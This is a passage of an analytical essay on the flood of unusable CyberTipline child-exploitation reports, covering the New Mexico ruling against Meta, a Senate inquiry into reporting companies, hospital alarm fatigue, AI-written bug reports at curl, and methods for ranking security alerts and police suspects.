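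The two appeals courts that accept a hash match, the Fifth Circuit in the Reddick case (2018) and the Sixth Circuit in the Miller case (2020), reasoned that the officer only confirms what the match already established. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in the Wilson case because a person learns more from looking at a picture than from a hash match. The Second Circuit agreed with the Ninth in the Maher case in October 2024, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. In the Tenth Circuit, which includes New Mexico, officers still get a warrant for unopened files because of the Ackerman decision.

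Grossman and colleagues urged the Supreme Court to settle the disagreement. Meanwhile, officers everywhere are safest getting a warrant, since a court may otherwise exclude the picture and all the evidence that followed from it. The judges in Ackerman predicted that police would "struggle not at all" to obtain these warrants, and courts do seem to grant them. The problem is the time police spend applying, especially for files that turn out to be memes.

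NCMEC gave the Stanford researchers figures on how often this happens. In 2023 it sent the task forces 591,917 actionable reports with at least one file attached. In 40% of them, the platform had not marked any of the files as viewed or publicly available. In another 8%, it had marked only some. (NCMEC can open unviewed files if the report is going to police abroad, so the restriction mainly affects American cases.)

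Congress can't easily solve this by ordering platforms to search for CSAM and open what they find. If the government compels a private company to search, the company becomes the government's agent and the Fourth Amendment applies to its searches. Courts have accepted evidence from platforms' scanning because the scanning is voluntary. For the same reason, NCMEC avoids telling companies what to put in their reports, and gives advice in calls and meetings instead of a written guide.

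Platforms leave some files unviewed because staff are limited and viewing harms moderators. Some employees also object to viewing the files because they regard each new viewing as a further harm to the child. The reporting form adds to the confusion because it has a box for whether the company viewed the "entire contents" of a file. Moderators at one platform stop a video as soon as they see abuse, so the platform leaves the box empty and explains why in a free-text field. Other platforms tick the box if someone viewed a matching file years earlier, which may not satisfy a court that follows Wilson.

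### The New Mexico trial

These problems came up in court in 2026, when New Mexico took Meta to trial over the safety of children on its platforms. Both sides presented evidence about Meta's reports to the CyberTipline, though most of the case concerned other matters, including teenagers' mental health and the recommendation of children's accounts to adults.

Jonathan Talley, who commands New Mexico's task force, testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". He also said that about 75% of Meta's reports for the state required a warrant, a higher rate than for any other platform, because nobody at Meta had reviewed them. Both statements appear in the First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

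NCMEC's evidence suggested that the problem was national. According to Hughes (2026), in *New Mexico jury hears about child sexual exploitation on Meta Platforms*, Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's exploited children division, testified that she had written to Meta in 2023 to say that its reports lacked credibility with police. Meta kept reporting the same viral images and memes. When someone shared CSAM from a hacked account, Meta's report named only the original owner, which led police to the wrong person. About two-thirds of the country's task forces had declined Meta's tips because of their poor quality.

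Even if recipients refused only some kinds of tip, the refusals show that reporting everything can lead to less review, because recipients lose patience with the sender. A useful report from Meta could go unread along with the rest. Meta presented its volume as a sign of diligence. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that the company found and reported more inappropriate content than anyone else in the industry.

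Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, said the company at times sent potentially useless tips because the federal reporting law required it to (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial*). Meta also argued that the shortage of police resources was itself a cause of the exploitation.

The first part of that defense is largely right. A platform that knows about an illegal meme has to report it, even if the police have little interest in it. Employees of other platforms described the same pressure in the Stanford interviews, which supports Meta on this point. In cross-examination, McNulty agreed that the law lets the provider choose what information to include in a report, so a report with little information isn't necessarily unlawful.

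But that concession also weakens Meta's defense. If Meta decides what its reports contain, the law allowed it to mark memes as memes, have someone open the files, or note that an account appeared to have been hacked. The reporting duty explains why Meta sent so many reports, but not why so many of them were hard to use.

The state's evidence has weaknesses too. "Junk" is one commander's description, and the judgment doesn't give figures for how many reports were wrong, showed memes or lacked information. The 75% figure is the share of reports that need a warrant, not the share that are worthless, and a report with an unopened file may lead straight to an abuser. The evidence also conflicted on whether the reports had improved. In testimony shown in February, McNulty said NCMEC had seen improvement over the previous two years or so, but she also described a "severe decline" in quality and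 quantity in 2024. In May a child protection executive told the judge of "ongoing quality issues", according to *Meta's Exploitation Reporting Needs Work, NM Judge Told* (Salvatore, 2026).

Meta lost both phases of the trial. In March the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. DRG News (2026) reported that the verdict concerned misleading statements and "unconscionable" trade practices, so we can't infer from it what the jurors thought of the tips. Judge Bryan Biedscheid considered the tips in the second phase. On August 6 he ruled that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, mostly for mental health treatment. He found that Meta's dealings with police and NCMEC kept them from using their limited resources efficiently, and he rejected the argument about police shortages. He wrote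 that Meta "cannot outsource the consequences" of problems on its platforms to the state and NCMEC. Meta said it would appeal, according to The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026).

The judge left the duty to report intact but shifted some of the reviewing to Meta. For five years, a person at Meta must review every report of new CSAM involving a New Mexico user before it goes to NCMEC. Meta must also ask NCMEC how to improve its reports, and either make the reasonable changes NCMEC requests or explain in writing why it can't. By the end of the period, Meta must raise its rate of detecting new CSAM by at least 5%. If Meta posts a bond, the five-year period pauses during any appeal.

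For new material, the order would remove many wrong flags and much of the need for warrants, at Meta's expense instead of the police's. But it requires human review only of new CSAM, and the memes and viral images that officers complained about are mostly old files that Meta's systems already recognize. Unless Meta chooses to open those too, or at least labels them properly, New Mexico's officers will still apply for warrants to look at them.

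## The case for cutting unusable reports before they arrive

The New Mexico order makes Meta do work that its reports had left to the police. It reflects a more general view that whoever sends a report should make it usable. The main argument for this view is that a platform that leaves out upload addresses can improve every later report by fixing its software once, while a detective has to make up for the missing address one report at a time, and often can't. But the platform has little reason to fix its software, because it doesn't pay for the detective's time.

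The best evidence for this view comes from hospitals, which have tried to stop bad alarms at the source and counted the results. Bedside monitor manufacturers are in much the same position as platforms, since they choose the factory settings but never have to answer the alarms. According to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023), manufacturers deliberately choose settings that produce many false alarms.

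### A month of alarms in San Francisco

In March 2013, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco recorded every monitor alarm in the medical center's five adult intensive care units. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) reports 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients in 31 days. Most only displayed a text message, but 381,560 made a sound. Each occupied bed averaged 187 audible alarms per day, or about one every eight minutes.

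Four nurse scientists then judged whether alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm were real, using stored recordings of each patient's heartbeat, blood pressure and oxygen level. Of the 12,671 alarms, 88.8% were false. A single patient accounted for 5,725 of them, which could have distorted the result. But even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

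The study found several causes, and each has a counterpart in abuse reports.

Some alarm limits did not suit the patient. One patient with a persistently irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, largely because the patient's heart rate hovered between 130 and 135 and the alarm limit was 130. The hospital had lowered the limit from the factory setting of 150, and no nurse raised it for this patient. Amazon's loose matching threshold caused the same problem on a far larger scale.

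The monitors also received seven views of the heart's electrical activity, called leads, but did not use all of them to detect heartbeats. In 91% of the false alarms for a stopped heart, at least one lead clearly showed a beat. X.AI, which makes the chatbot Grok, also left out information that it could evidently have supplied. More than 90% of its 2025 reports were unusable to police because they contained too little information about the user. X.AI later sent them all again with more information, including locations.

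Faulty sensors mattered less than the researchers expected. Electrodes dry out or come loose, but only about 9% of the false alarms occurred when the signal was poor. In child abuse reporting, the equivalent of a faulty sensor is a platform that never records what the police need. An Amazon representative told NCMEC that the company had intentionally designed its systems not to keep information about the content or the user.

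Finally, many alarms were accurate but called for no action. The most common type, with 854,901 alarms, concerned extra heartbeats that doctors used to treat with drugs. In 1989 a controlled trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo, so doctors stopped treating these beats, but monitors went on flagging them. Reports of viral memes are the obvious counterpart, although the evidence for ignoring them is much weaker, because police have only their experience that such reports rarely help an investigation, not a trial that measured outcomes.

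### How hospitals reduce alarms

The simplest remedy is to change the default settings for a whole unit. UCSF silenced one alarm for a fairly slow abnormal heart rhythm, which had sounded 4,361 times in the month. About 95% of those alarms were false, and guidelines recommend no treatment even when the rhythm is real. The manufacturer had set this alarm to a silent message, but the hospital had made it audible. Silencing it again removes only about 1% of all alarm sounds.

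Another remedy is for the monitor to wait briefly before sounding and stay silent if the reading returns to normal. One earlier analysis found that waiting 15 seconds instead of five could prevent 70% of alarms, but it only used old data and did not measure what happened to patients.

The UCSF alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, show how much the length of the delay matters. There were 168 real alarms, excluding those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 25 of these episodes lasted at least ten seconds, so a ten-second delay would have prevented 85% of the alarms. Twelve lasted at least 30 seconds, and all twelve were life-threatening. If the alarm had sounded only after 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines first recommend treatment, nurses would have heard about all twelve emergencies half a minute late.

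Nurses can also prepare the skin better and replace electrodes every day. This helps when the electrodes make poor contact, but not when a patient brushes their teeth and the movement looks like a lethal rhythm. Brief movements like this appeared to cause many of the false alarms at UCSF.

The last remedy is for a nurse to set alarm limits for each patient, based on the patient's usual readings, so that only a real change triggers an alarm. Busy nurses often don't do this. Only a third of the UCSF patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker setting switched on. Drew and colleagues therefore want the monitor to suggest a new limit after repeated alarms, and to suggest restoring the old one when the patient improves.

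*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen et al., 2014) reports that audible alarms at Boston Medical Center fell by 89% after the hospital changed its settings, with no adverse events reported. This was a much larger reduction than UCSF's change could achieve. Boston gave the highest alarm level to the slow rhythm that UCSF had silenced, so that nurses would look at it immediately, whereas Drew and colleagues saw no reason to disturb staff for a harmless rhythm. The disagreement suggests that the consequences of either choice had barely been measured.

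### What "no adverse events" can show

The Boston result is good evidence that a hospital can get rid of most of its noise, but much weaker evidence that doing so is safe. Monitors count alarms automatically, but a missed emergency is recorded only if someone notices that an alarm should have sounded. A patient who dies after a late response may appear to have died of the illness. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of the new settings from the effects of other changes, such as in staff training or how sick the patients were.

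Even perfect records would contain few emergencies. At UCSF, 17 of the 461 patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month. If new settings caused the monitors to miss one arrest in ten, the chance of catching all 17 would still be 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%, so a hospital could easily conclude that dangerous settings were safe. To be 95% confident that the settings miss fewer than one arrest in 100, it would need about 300 arrests in a row without a miss. At UCSF's rate, that would take all five units nearly a year and a half.

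Drew and colleagues were confident that the monitors had missed no lethal events, because several alarms preceded each of the 17 arrests, but they did not count missed events in general. Their finding is reassuring about the hospital's existing settings, which produced many alarms, but not about settings that would produce fewer.

A randomized trial can provide better evidence because it compares similar patients under old and new settings at the same time. The UCSF team was running one when it published its study. The trial combined a 20-second delay for low-oxygen alarms with a lower limit, 88% instead of 90%, and measured harm to patients as well as the number of alarms.

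### Making abuse reports usable

American law lets platforms decide nearly everything a report contains. NCMEC's president, Michelle DeLaune (2025), asked Congress in March to require timely and substantive reports, and her colleague Lauren Coffren (2025) told the Senate in December that the law still didn't require them.

In the meantime, NCMEC applies a rough standard by publicly listing any company that filed at least 100 reports in a year if more than half of them lacked enough information to establish where the offense took place. Platforms sent at least 2.1 million reports with this fault in 2025. Amazon sent 1.1 million of them, so improving its reports could do more than improving those from hundreds of small senders.

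It makes sense to require a location in a report about a user's account, but less sense for a picture that a company finds while scanning the public web, where there may be no user to locate. The most useful field for such a picture is the web address, which lets NCMEC ask for the picture's removal. So a legal standard would need to require different fields for different kinds of report.

Some useful fields are very specific, such as the port number, which police need because many customers of an internet provider can share one IP address. Meta (2026) told the Senate that it began including port numbers in January 2025. It also began including at least 30 messages in every report about a chat. A longer excerpt might include the child mentioning their age, which matters because Meta's software sometimes classifies a self-declared adult as a child. Police had complained that Meta's reports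 didn't explain why, and without an explanation they couldn't persuade a judge to order the release of the account's records.

Labels help the recipient sort reports without deleting any. Meta and NCMEC introduced a label for unsolicited obscene material sent to a child, so that NCMEC could mark the less serious cases as informational instead of sending them to the task forces. According to Meta, an error in NCMEC's software sent those cases to the task forces anyway, and fixing it cut the number of non-CSAM reports the task forces received by about 45%. This is Meta's account of NCMEC's mistake, but if it is right, that mistake caused a large part of the overload that police blamed on Meta.

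A good label for generated content has to show what the AI did, which the "Generative AI" checkbox doesn't. X.AI now includes the user's prompt in its reports when there is one, giving investigators a clue to the user's intentions that many AI-linked reports lack.

Bundling reports of viral posts also keeps the details. NCMEC's Souras told Congress that a bundled report still lists every user and incident, and that only Meta was using the feature at the time. Discord, a chat service, plans to combine reports into 12-hour batches to reduce duplicates, which is closer to the hospitals' delay. The delay is harmless for a meme but could be disastrous for a child being blackmailed that evening, so urgent reports would have to bypass the batch.

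Senders also need to know which reports turned out to be useful. NCMEC has a form on which police can record whether they identified a victim and whether the information helped. But DeLaune (2023) told senators in written answers that most agencies gave little or no feedback. Platforms are therefore trying to improve their reports without knowing which ones helped police find a child.

### The Senate inquiry

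In March 2026, Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Judiciary Committee, asked NCMEC which companies sent poor reports and what they had done about it. Grassley (2026) was particularly concerned about missing locations. NCMEC named eight companies that together sent more than 17 million reports in 2025, or 81% of the total. In April, Grassley opened an inquiry into all eight. The faults in this table come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), and the changes come from the committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

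| Company | Reports in 2025 | A fault NCMEC found | A change listed by NCMEC in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | nearly 11 million | Police could not pursue many of its enticement and trafficking reports | More notes giving context |
| TikTok | 3.6 million | Routinely reported content unrelated to child exploitation | Far fewer such reports |
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | No location or suspect information | Human review of web matches before reporting |
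| Snapchat | 752,000 | Too little substance in reports about chats | More chat history |
| Discord | 490,000 | No location or account details for people in reported chats | Details included or available to police |
| X.AI | 135,000 | Over 90% unusable at first | Old reports sent again with user details |
| Grindr | 111,000 | Location in only 4% of reports, down from 35% in 2024 | 7,000 reports sent again, 54,000 more promised |
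| Roblox | 65,000 | Did not identify the child in reported chats | Clearer identification of victims |

In August, NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies had significantly improved their reporting. TikTok had earlier told NCMEC that it was busy with other priorities and couldn't say when it would fix the problem. Public pressure from a senator seems to have worked within a few months, after NCMEC's private requests had failed.

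But the inquiry also gets credit for changes that came before it. The committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech's Feet to the Fire*, published in June, presents Meta's port numbers and location coordinates as responses to NCMEC's concerns, although Meta had introduced both by April 2025. X.AI had already sent its old reports again by the time NCMEC answered Grassley in March. Other changes are tiny, such as Meta's fix for a fault that had produced about 3,900 duplicates, or fewer than one in 2,500 of its reports that year.

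The committee's August summary also doesn't give the share of reports that police could use before and after the changes. Even the earlier figures are uncertain. NCMEC said more than 80% of Snapchat's reports were unusable to police, but that figure covered only reports on which police had sent feedback. If officers are more likely to send feedback when a report annoys them, the true share of unusable reports is lower.

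### AI-written reports at curl

Software projects have recently had the same problem with AI-generated reports. A small team, many of them volunteers, maintains curl, a free program for transferring data whose code many other programs rely on. The team also examines reports of security flaws, and for years curl paid people who reported real ones. During 2025, people began sending many AI-written reports of flaws that didn't exist, and each could look plausible until an expert checked it.

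Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, first tried to discourage people from submitting them. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, he added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. People answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Ridiculing them publicly helped only a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards.

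By April the false reports had almost disappeared. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, wrote that 15% to 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, the same share as before the AI reports began or slightly more. He doesn't credit the end of payments for the improvement. He told the Swedish electronics site etn.se that the main reason was better AI tools, and that many other projects had seen the same change (etn.se's *New problem*). The tools were reporting fewer nonexistent flaws, but the people using them hadn't necessarily become more careful.

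The improvement didn't reduce the work. Reports came in at about twice the rate of 2025, and in May the curl team was receiving more than one a day, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quoted. Correct reports take work too, because each one needs a fix, a test and a public warning, while a false report takes hours to disprove. In July, curl refused all vulnerability reports for a month so that its maintainers could recover. They had feared a flood of reports when they reopened, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, recorded only seven in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability of low severity.

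curl began receiving large numbers of reports again in the autumn. Since October 26, it has asked people to report minor flaws in public so that outsiders can help assess them. In November it received 45 reports at once from an AI scanner run by Anthropic. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counted five real vulnerabilities and 36 ordinary bugs. Three other reports described no bug, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the flaw it described. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they classify bugs as vulnerabilities much too readily.

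Stenberg's advice to reporters applies the principle that the sender should do the work. A good report includes a short program that triggers the flaw, and a reporter who leaves it out will "push that work to the receiving end" (*Do excellent vulnerability reports*). AI tools now write these programs easily, so reporters can include one with little effort.

Hotlines can learn from curl that asking senders to label their own reports works poorly when the label counts against them, although platforms are at least identifiable companies that can't come back under a new name. They can also learn that better reports don't necessarily mean less work. If every platform supplied a correct address and a full chat history, detectives would waste less time, but they would also have many more cases worth investigating and no more people to do it. Police can't use curl's latest remedy, because they can't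 publish abuse reports and ask strangers for help.

### Cases that never reach the police

The main objection to cutting reports at the source is that the platform may cut the wrong ones, and nobody downstream would know. A detective can return to a low-priority report if the suspect's name comes up again, but only if the platform sent it.

The curl case suggests that a crude filter could lose valuable reports. According to *curl Removes Bug Bounties* (Tsai, 2026), Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports even before the rewards ended. On September 15, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's scanner to find one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in years. A ban on AI-assisted reports would have excluded that report, and if it had arrived during the July pause, the maintainers would probably have left it unread until August. After the pause, Stenberg admitted he didn't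 yet know whether it had given attackers an advantage, though he thought it unlikely (Stenberg, 2026, *What the bliss taught us*).

Some requests to platforms about abuse reports conflict. NCMEC criticized Meta for failing on 11 occasions to escalate a child's suicidal thoughts. Meta replied that NCMEC had asked it to limit such reports to the most urgent cases. We can't tell whether the narrower rule caused those 11 failures, but it does make such failures more likely. NCMEC also found that Roblox, a gaming platform, reported far fewer cases of sadistic exploitation on its platform than members of the public did. Roblox has since promised a new reporting threshold that will reduce unusable reports, but the threshold could also exclude some of the cases NCMEC wants.

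Better filtering and less careful searching both reduce the number of reports, so they are hard to tell apart from outside a company. Reports from Google, Discord, Microsoft and X fell sharply after the REPORT Act, and letters to the companies released by Sen. Blackburn's office (2025) called the drop "puzzling and deeply troubling". The drop might have been good or bad news, but the totals alone weren't enough to tell.

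Supporters of cutting reports at the source can reply that most of the remedies don't hide anything. A port number, a longer chat excerpt or a meme label adds information, and a bundled report still lists every user. The objection is strong only against remedies that stop a report from being sent, such as stricter thresholds. But sending every report can also lose cases, since most of the task forces had begun refusing Meta's tips.

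That reply is convincing for added information, which I expect few people would oppose. For stricter thresholds, it is convincing only if someone checks what the filter removes. A platform could have its staff review a random sample of the discarded files and share the results with NCMEC. NCMEC could also compare a platform's reports with those from the public, which is how it noticed the gap at Roblox.

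Amazon's case shows why such a check matters. A stricter threshold would have spared its staff most of their review but might have missed some of the real CSAM they found. Amazon's letter to Grassley gives no estimate of how much CSAM its new filters miss.

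## The case for ranking reports and reviewing from the top

Ranking avoids the risk that a platform filters out the wrong report, because every report enters the queue and stays on file. Reviewers start with the most promising reports and work down until they run out of time.

A ranked queue adapts to weekly changes in the number of reports and available officers better than a fixed threshold does. Suppose a police unit examines every report that scores above a threshold and none below, and about 40 reports a day score above it. On a day when the unit can examine 60, officers run out of work while reports just below the threshold go unread. On a day when it can examine only 25, fifteen reports above the threshold have to wait, and officers have no guidance on which fifteen. With a ranked queue, they can examine the top 60 on the first day and the top 25 on the second without changing a setting.

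This helps only if the order is much better than chance. The most detailed tests of that come from computer security.

### Risk-based alerting

Many SOCs use risk-based alerting, a method that dates from 2018 and that the software company Splunk popularized. Software gives every alert a risk score and adds up the scores for each computer or user. Analysts see a case only when the total crosses a threshold. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outgoing traffic are each too ordinary to investigate, but all three on one machine in one day may mean that malicious software is stealing data.

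Companies have reported impressive results, including an 80% cut in alerts, but that figure doesn't show how many attacks the analysts missed. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) found that peer-reviewed evaluation of the commercial systems remains limited.

In September 2026, Uetz and colleagues published the first systematic evaluation. They dropped the threshold, used the scores to rank alerts, and tested five hypotheses about which alerts should rank highest. Three of these (accumulation, variety and rarity) came from rules in Splunk's guides and conference talks. The researchers added the other two, severity and aperiodicity.

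Their main measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a queue of five alerts has true ones in first and fourth place. There are six ways to pair a true alert with a false one. The first alert outranks all three false ones and the fourth outranks only the last, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. A perfect order scores 1, a random order averages 0.5, and a reversed order scores 0.

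The researchers used eight datasets, each containing between 170 and 23,116 alerts. The table shows each hypothesis with the time window that gave its best average.

| Hypothesis | An alert ranks higher if | Mean AUROC | Datasets better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | the detection rule has a higher severity level | 0.72 | 6 of 8 |
| Accumulation | many alerts concern the same machine within a minute | 0.81 | 7 of 8 |
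| Variety | different kinds of alert concern the same machine within an hour | 0.87 | 8 of 8 |
| Rarity | few alerts of its type occur within a day | 0.48 | 3 of 8 |
| Aperiodicity | alerts of its type don't recur at regular intervals | 0.57 | 5 of 8 |
| All five combined | its weighted average score is higher | 0.92 | 8 of 8 |

To combine the hypotheses fairly, the researchers found the best weights for each dataset, then tested each dataset with the average weights from the other seven. Variety received 44% of the weight on average and accumulation 24%. Rarity and aperiodicity received 10% each, and leaving both out made almost no difference (the mean AUROC was then 0.93).

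The practical benefit is clearest in the dataset where true alerts were rarest, 44 out of 9,186. If analysts could review only the top 10%, they would see 43 of the 44 with the combined ranking and about 29 with ranking by severity. But the top 10% is still 919 alerts, so even with the combined ranking they would read about 20 false alerts for every true one. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on the ratio of true to false alerts, so a ranking can have an excellent AUROC and still give analysts mostly false alerts.

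### What the evaluation leaves open

Seven of the eight datasets came from testbeds, which are artificial networks with simulated users. The eighth came from a real company, but the researchers staged the attack. The ranking did very well on the company's data, which suggests that the testbeds weren't simply easier. Four datasets covered less than two hours each, and the ranking did worst on those. Without them, the mean AUROC was 0.99.

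Speed is a bigger problem. The best version scored each alert using the alerts before and after it, so analysts had to wait about half an hour for a score. When the researchers used only earlier alerts, the mean fell from 0.92 to 0.75. An abuse report may likewise look unimportant until a second one arrives, so its rank would have to change as new reports come in.

The evaluation also assumed that every alert takes equally long to review. Uetz and colleagues acknowledge that this may oversimplify, and it would be badly wrong for abuse reports, which can take from a few minutes for a meme to six months for a full investigation. No analysts took part, so we don't know whether they would trust the ranking enough to leave the bottom of the queue unreviewed.

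A more important difference is that 44 true abuse reports might concern 44 children, so a reviewer who missed one might not find that child through the other 43. The 44 true alerts in the example all came from one simulated attack, which an analyst who missed one alert could still discover through the rest.

### Microsoft's ranking

Microsoft has tested ranking on real queues. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe the system that orders incidents (groups of related alerts) for tens of thousands of customers of Microsoft Defender, its security product. It adapts a formula from search engines. Each incident is a collection of components, such as the detection rule, the attack technique and the importance of the machine. The incident's score is

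score = sum over components of (rarity × adjusted frequency).

A component's rarity is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of all past incidents to those that contained it. The frequency adjustment makes each repetition count for less than the one before, so a noisy detector can't push an incident to the top through repetition alone.

Microsoft's experts went through the full queues of 1,000 customers and chose the incidents that analysts should see first, without knowing how the system had ranked them. On average, 92.8% of the system's top ten were also in the experts' top ten. The overlap was 52.1% when incidents were ordered by severity, 46.7% by number of alerts and 13.7% by time, which was only slightly better than the 9.5% expected by chance.

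Much of the improvement came from experts' adjustments, which mostly lowered the weight of components they knew to be unhelpful. These adjustments raised the score from 78.6%, with the standard search formula, to 90.3%. Most of the remaining improvement came from limiting how many rare components one alert could contribute, which was necessary because some detectors attach long lists of unusual labels to harmless events.

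These figures measure agreement with experts, not attacks stopped. The experts and the people who made the adjustments were security researchers working with Microsoft's system, so they may overlook the same things. Freitas and colleagues also found that analysts interacted with 5.8% more of the incidents in the system's top ten than in a top ten chosen by severity. This is weaker evidence because people tend to open whatever is at the top of a list.

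### Applying the hypotheses to abuse reports

Nobody has tested these five hypotheses on CyberTipline reports, and they differ in how well they carry over.

Variety of evidence looks the most promising. It is hard to find an innocent explanation for a hash match on one platform, suspicious messages to a child on another, and a parent's complaint, all together. In a computer network, a misconfigured program tends to trigger the same rule repeatedly, while an attack triggers several different rules. Similarly, someone who keeps sharing a meme will mostly generate the same kind of report.

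Ranking by accumulation would give priority to accounts with several reports. This could mislead, because the number of reports depends on how a platform submits them. A teenager who posts the same shocking video in ten group chats might generate ten reports on one platform and a single bundled report on another. Counting separate incidents or distinct files would be safer.

The obvious equivalent of severity is the seriousness of the abuse in the image. CEOP, a British police body for child protection, advises against judging risk by the severity of the images alone or the size of a collection alone, and tells officers to consider the suspect's access to children as well. Someone who is abusing a child may have come to police attention over a single, less serious picture.

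Ranking by rarity is easier to justify for abuse reports than for computer network alerts. A photograph that nobody has seen before may show a child who is still being abused, while one that has circulated for 20 years probably doesn't. But a classifier can also wrongly flag a new picture of an adult, and anyone with an image generator can produce unlimited new files. In the security tests, ranking by rarity failed partly because one attack can set off thousands of identical alerts. In two datasets, it ranked the alerts almost exactly backwards because the attack produced the common alerts and ordinary activity produced the rare ones.

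Aperiodicity is of little use for ranking abuse reports. Computers run many harmless tasks on a schedule, so regular timing can suggest that a security alert is false. But the timing of abuse reports often depends on when the platform sends them. Discord's planned 12-hour batches would make every report from the service look regular, whatever its users had done.

None of the five hypotheses covers access to children, so evidence on access has to come from the police. The closest equivalent in security is giving a higher score to an especially important machine. Uetz and colleagues left out such adjustments because people choose them subjectively.

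### How police rank suspects

British police use the Kent Internet Risk Assessment Tool (KIRAT) to decide which people suspected of having abusive images to investigate first. It is designed to identify those most likely to abuse children in person as well. Researchers at the University of Liverpool helped develop it as part of work they began in 2011 with the National Crime Agency (NCA), according to the university's *Research helping to safeguard children across the world* (2022).

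In *KIRAT*, Long, Alison and colleagues (2016) examined the second version of the tool using police files on 374 people convicted of image offenses. Of these, 170 had also been convicted or accused of sexual offenses against children in person (contact offenses). The researchers coded 166 variables and kept 17, which they arranged in a four-step decision tree. An officer considers previous convictions, access to children, current evidence of behavior online and offline, and other relevant factors.

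| Group | High or very high risk | Low or medium risk |
|---|---|---|
| 170 with known or alleged contact offenses | 166 (97.6%) | 4 (2.4%) |
| 204 without | 77 (37.7%) | 127 (62.3%) |

KIRAT put very few known contact offenders in the lower tiers, which is the mistake police most want to avoid, but it crowded the upper tiers. In this sample, 45% had known or alleged contact offenses. If the figure among new suspects were 10%, the same rates would put about 437 of every 1,000 suspects in the upper tiers, and only 98 of those would be contact offenders. Police could then postpone just over half of the queue, but they would still need another way to order the rest.

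The tool may also perform worse on new suspects. Long and colleagues appear to have chosen the variables and measured the accuracy on the same files, whereas Uetz and colleagues tested each dataset with weights derived from the other datasets. Files on convicted people may contain facts that police learned only by investigating. Past contact offenses also help define the higher-risk group and influence the rating, so the tool may look better at finding unknown abusers than it is.

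Rhodes (2023), in *An Evidence-based Approach to Prioritising Indecent Images of Children Offenders*, addressed that last problem with a sample of 1,148 male offenders in 12 countries. After Rhodes removed the two items on past contact offenses, the model still distinguished the two groups to a statistically significant degree. So the other factors help, although statistical significance doesn't measure how many abusers the reduced model would miss. Rhodes also found that training didn't make officers more accurate at identifying the risk factors, but most were already experienced with KIRAT and identified them well before the training.

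Predicting what people will do is harder still. *Validation Study of the CPORT Using a Scottish Sample* tested a related tool that estimates whether image offenders will reoffend. The tool's AUROC was 0.78 for any new sexual offense and 0.74 for a new image offense. Both results are useful but well below the 0.92 for network alerts.

### Priority tiers and the cases left waiting

KIRAT applies only to adult male suspects. In November 2023, the NCA and the National Police Chiefs' Council introduced a second tool that also covers women and suspects under 18. It sorts cases into tiers, each with a suggested response time, and sets a schedule for reviewing cases that miss that time.

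Inspectors found in 2023 that police forces often dealt with very high-risk cases within a day but often missed the recommended times for high-, medium- and low-risk ones, according to the Jersey Evening Post. The problem persisted in later inspections. *The policing response to the investigation of online child sexual abuse*, published in April 2026 by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, describes one force with 81 cases awaiting action. Some were more than a year old, and the force didn't know the age of others. It had not checked whether any of the suspects had become more dangerous.

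A long wait also makes the original ranking less reliable. A suspect may move in with a family or start a job at a school, and a rating from the previous year won't reflect it. Microsoft's system typically updates an incident's score within five seconds of new information. HMICFRS audited ten cases at another force and found that officers had not updated the intelligence in any of them while waiting for devices to be examined. To catch such changes, Gwent Police in Wales flags suspects and their addresses in its intelligence and call systems, which forward anything new to a dedicated inbox. Staff check it every day and reassess the risk where necessary.

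Access to children can also be a misleading measure of risk if officers define it narrowly. Some forces told inspectors that they imposed bail conditions only on suspects who were high risk or had direct access to children, according to Police Professional's *Forces struggling to keep pace with rising online child sexual abuse* (2026). This practice overlooks suspects who reach children through a phone.

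In the United States, NCMEC's labels provide a much coarser ranking. In 2025 it escalated about 0.25% of the reports it received as urgent and marked a much larger group as informational. Most of the rest were plain referrals, and a detective can't use that label to choose among them. Individual reports also carry a priority rating, but one officer told the Stanford researchers that many big cases began with single-file reports that had the lowest rating.

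### Reports without enough information

That officer's experience points to the main objection to ranking, which is that no formula can separate two reports that contain the same facts. KIRAT requires information about a suspect's convictions and access to children, but a new CyberTipline report may contain only an IP address and a picture. Police may need a subpoena just to learn whose connection it was. Even when they have a name, HMICFRS says, they can't know the full risk until they have searched the suspect's home and devices.

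Missing information can also distort the ranking. If the software treats an empty field as a sign of low risk, a child's case can end up at the bottom because a platform left out the location. If it treats the field as average risk, thousands of incomplete reports will bunch together in the middle. Security teams face the same problem, and Ndichu and colleagues conclude that organizations without good information about their machines and users are unlikely to benefit from advanced ranking.

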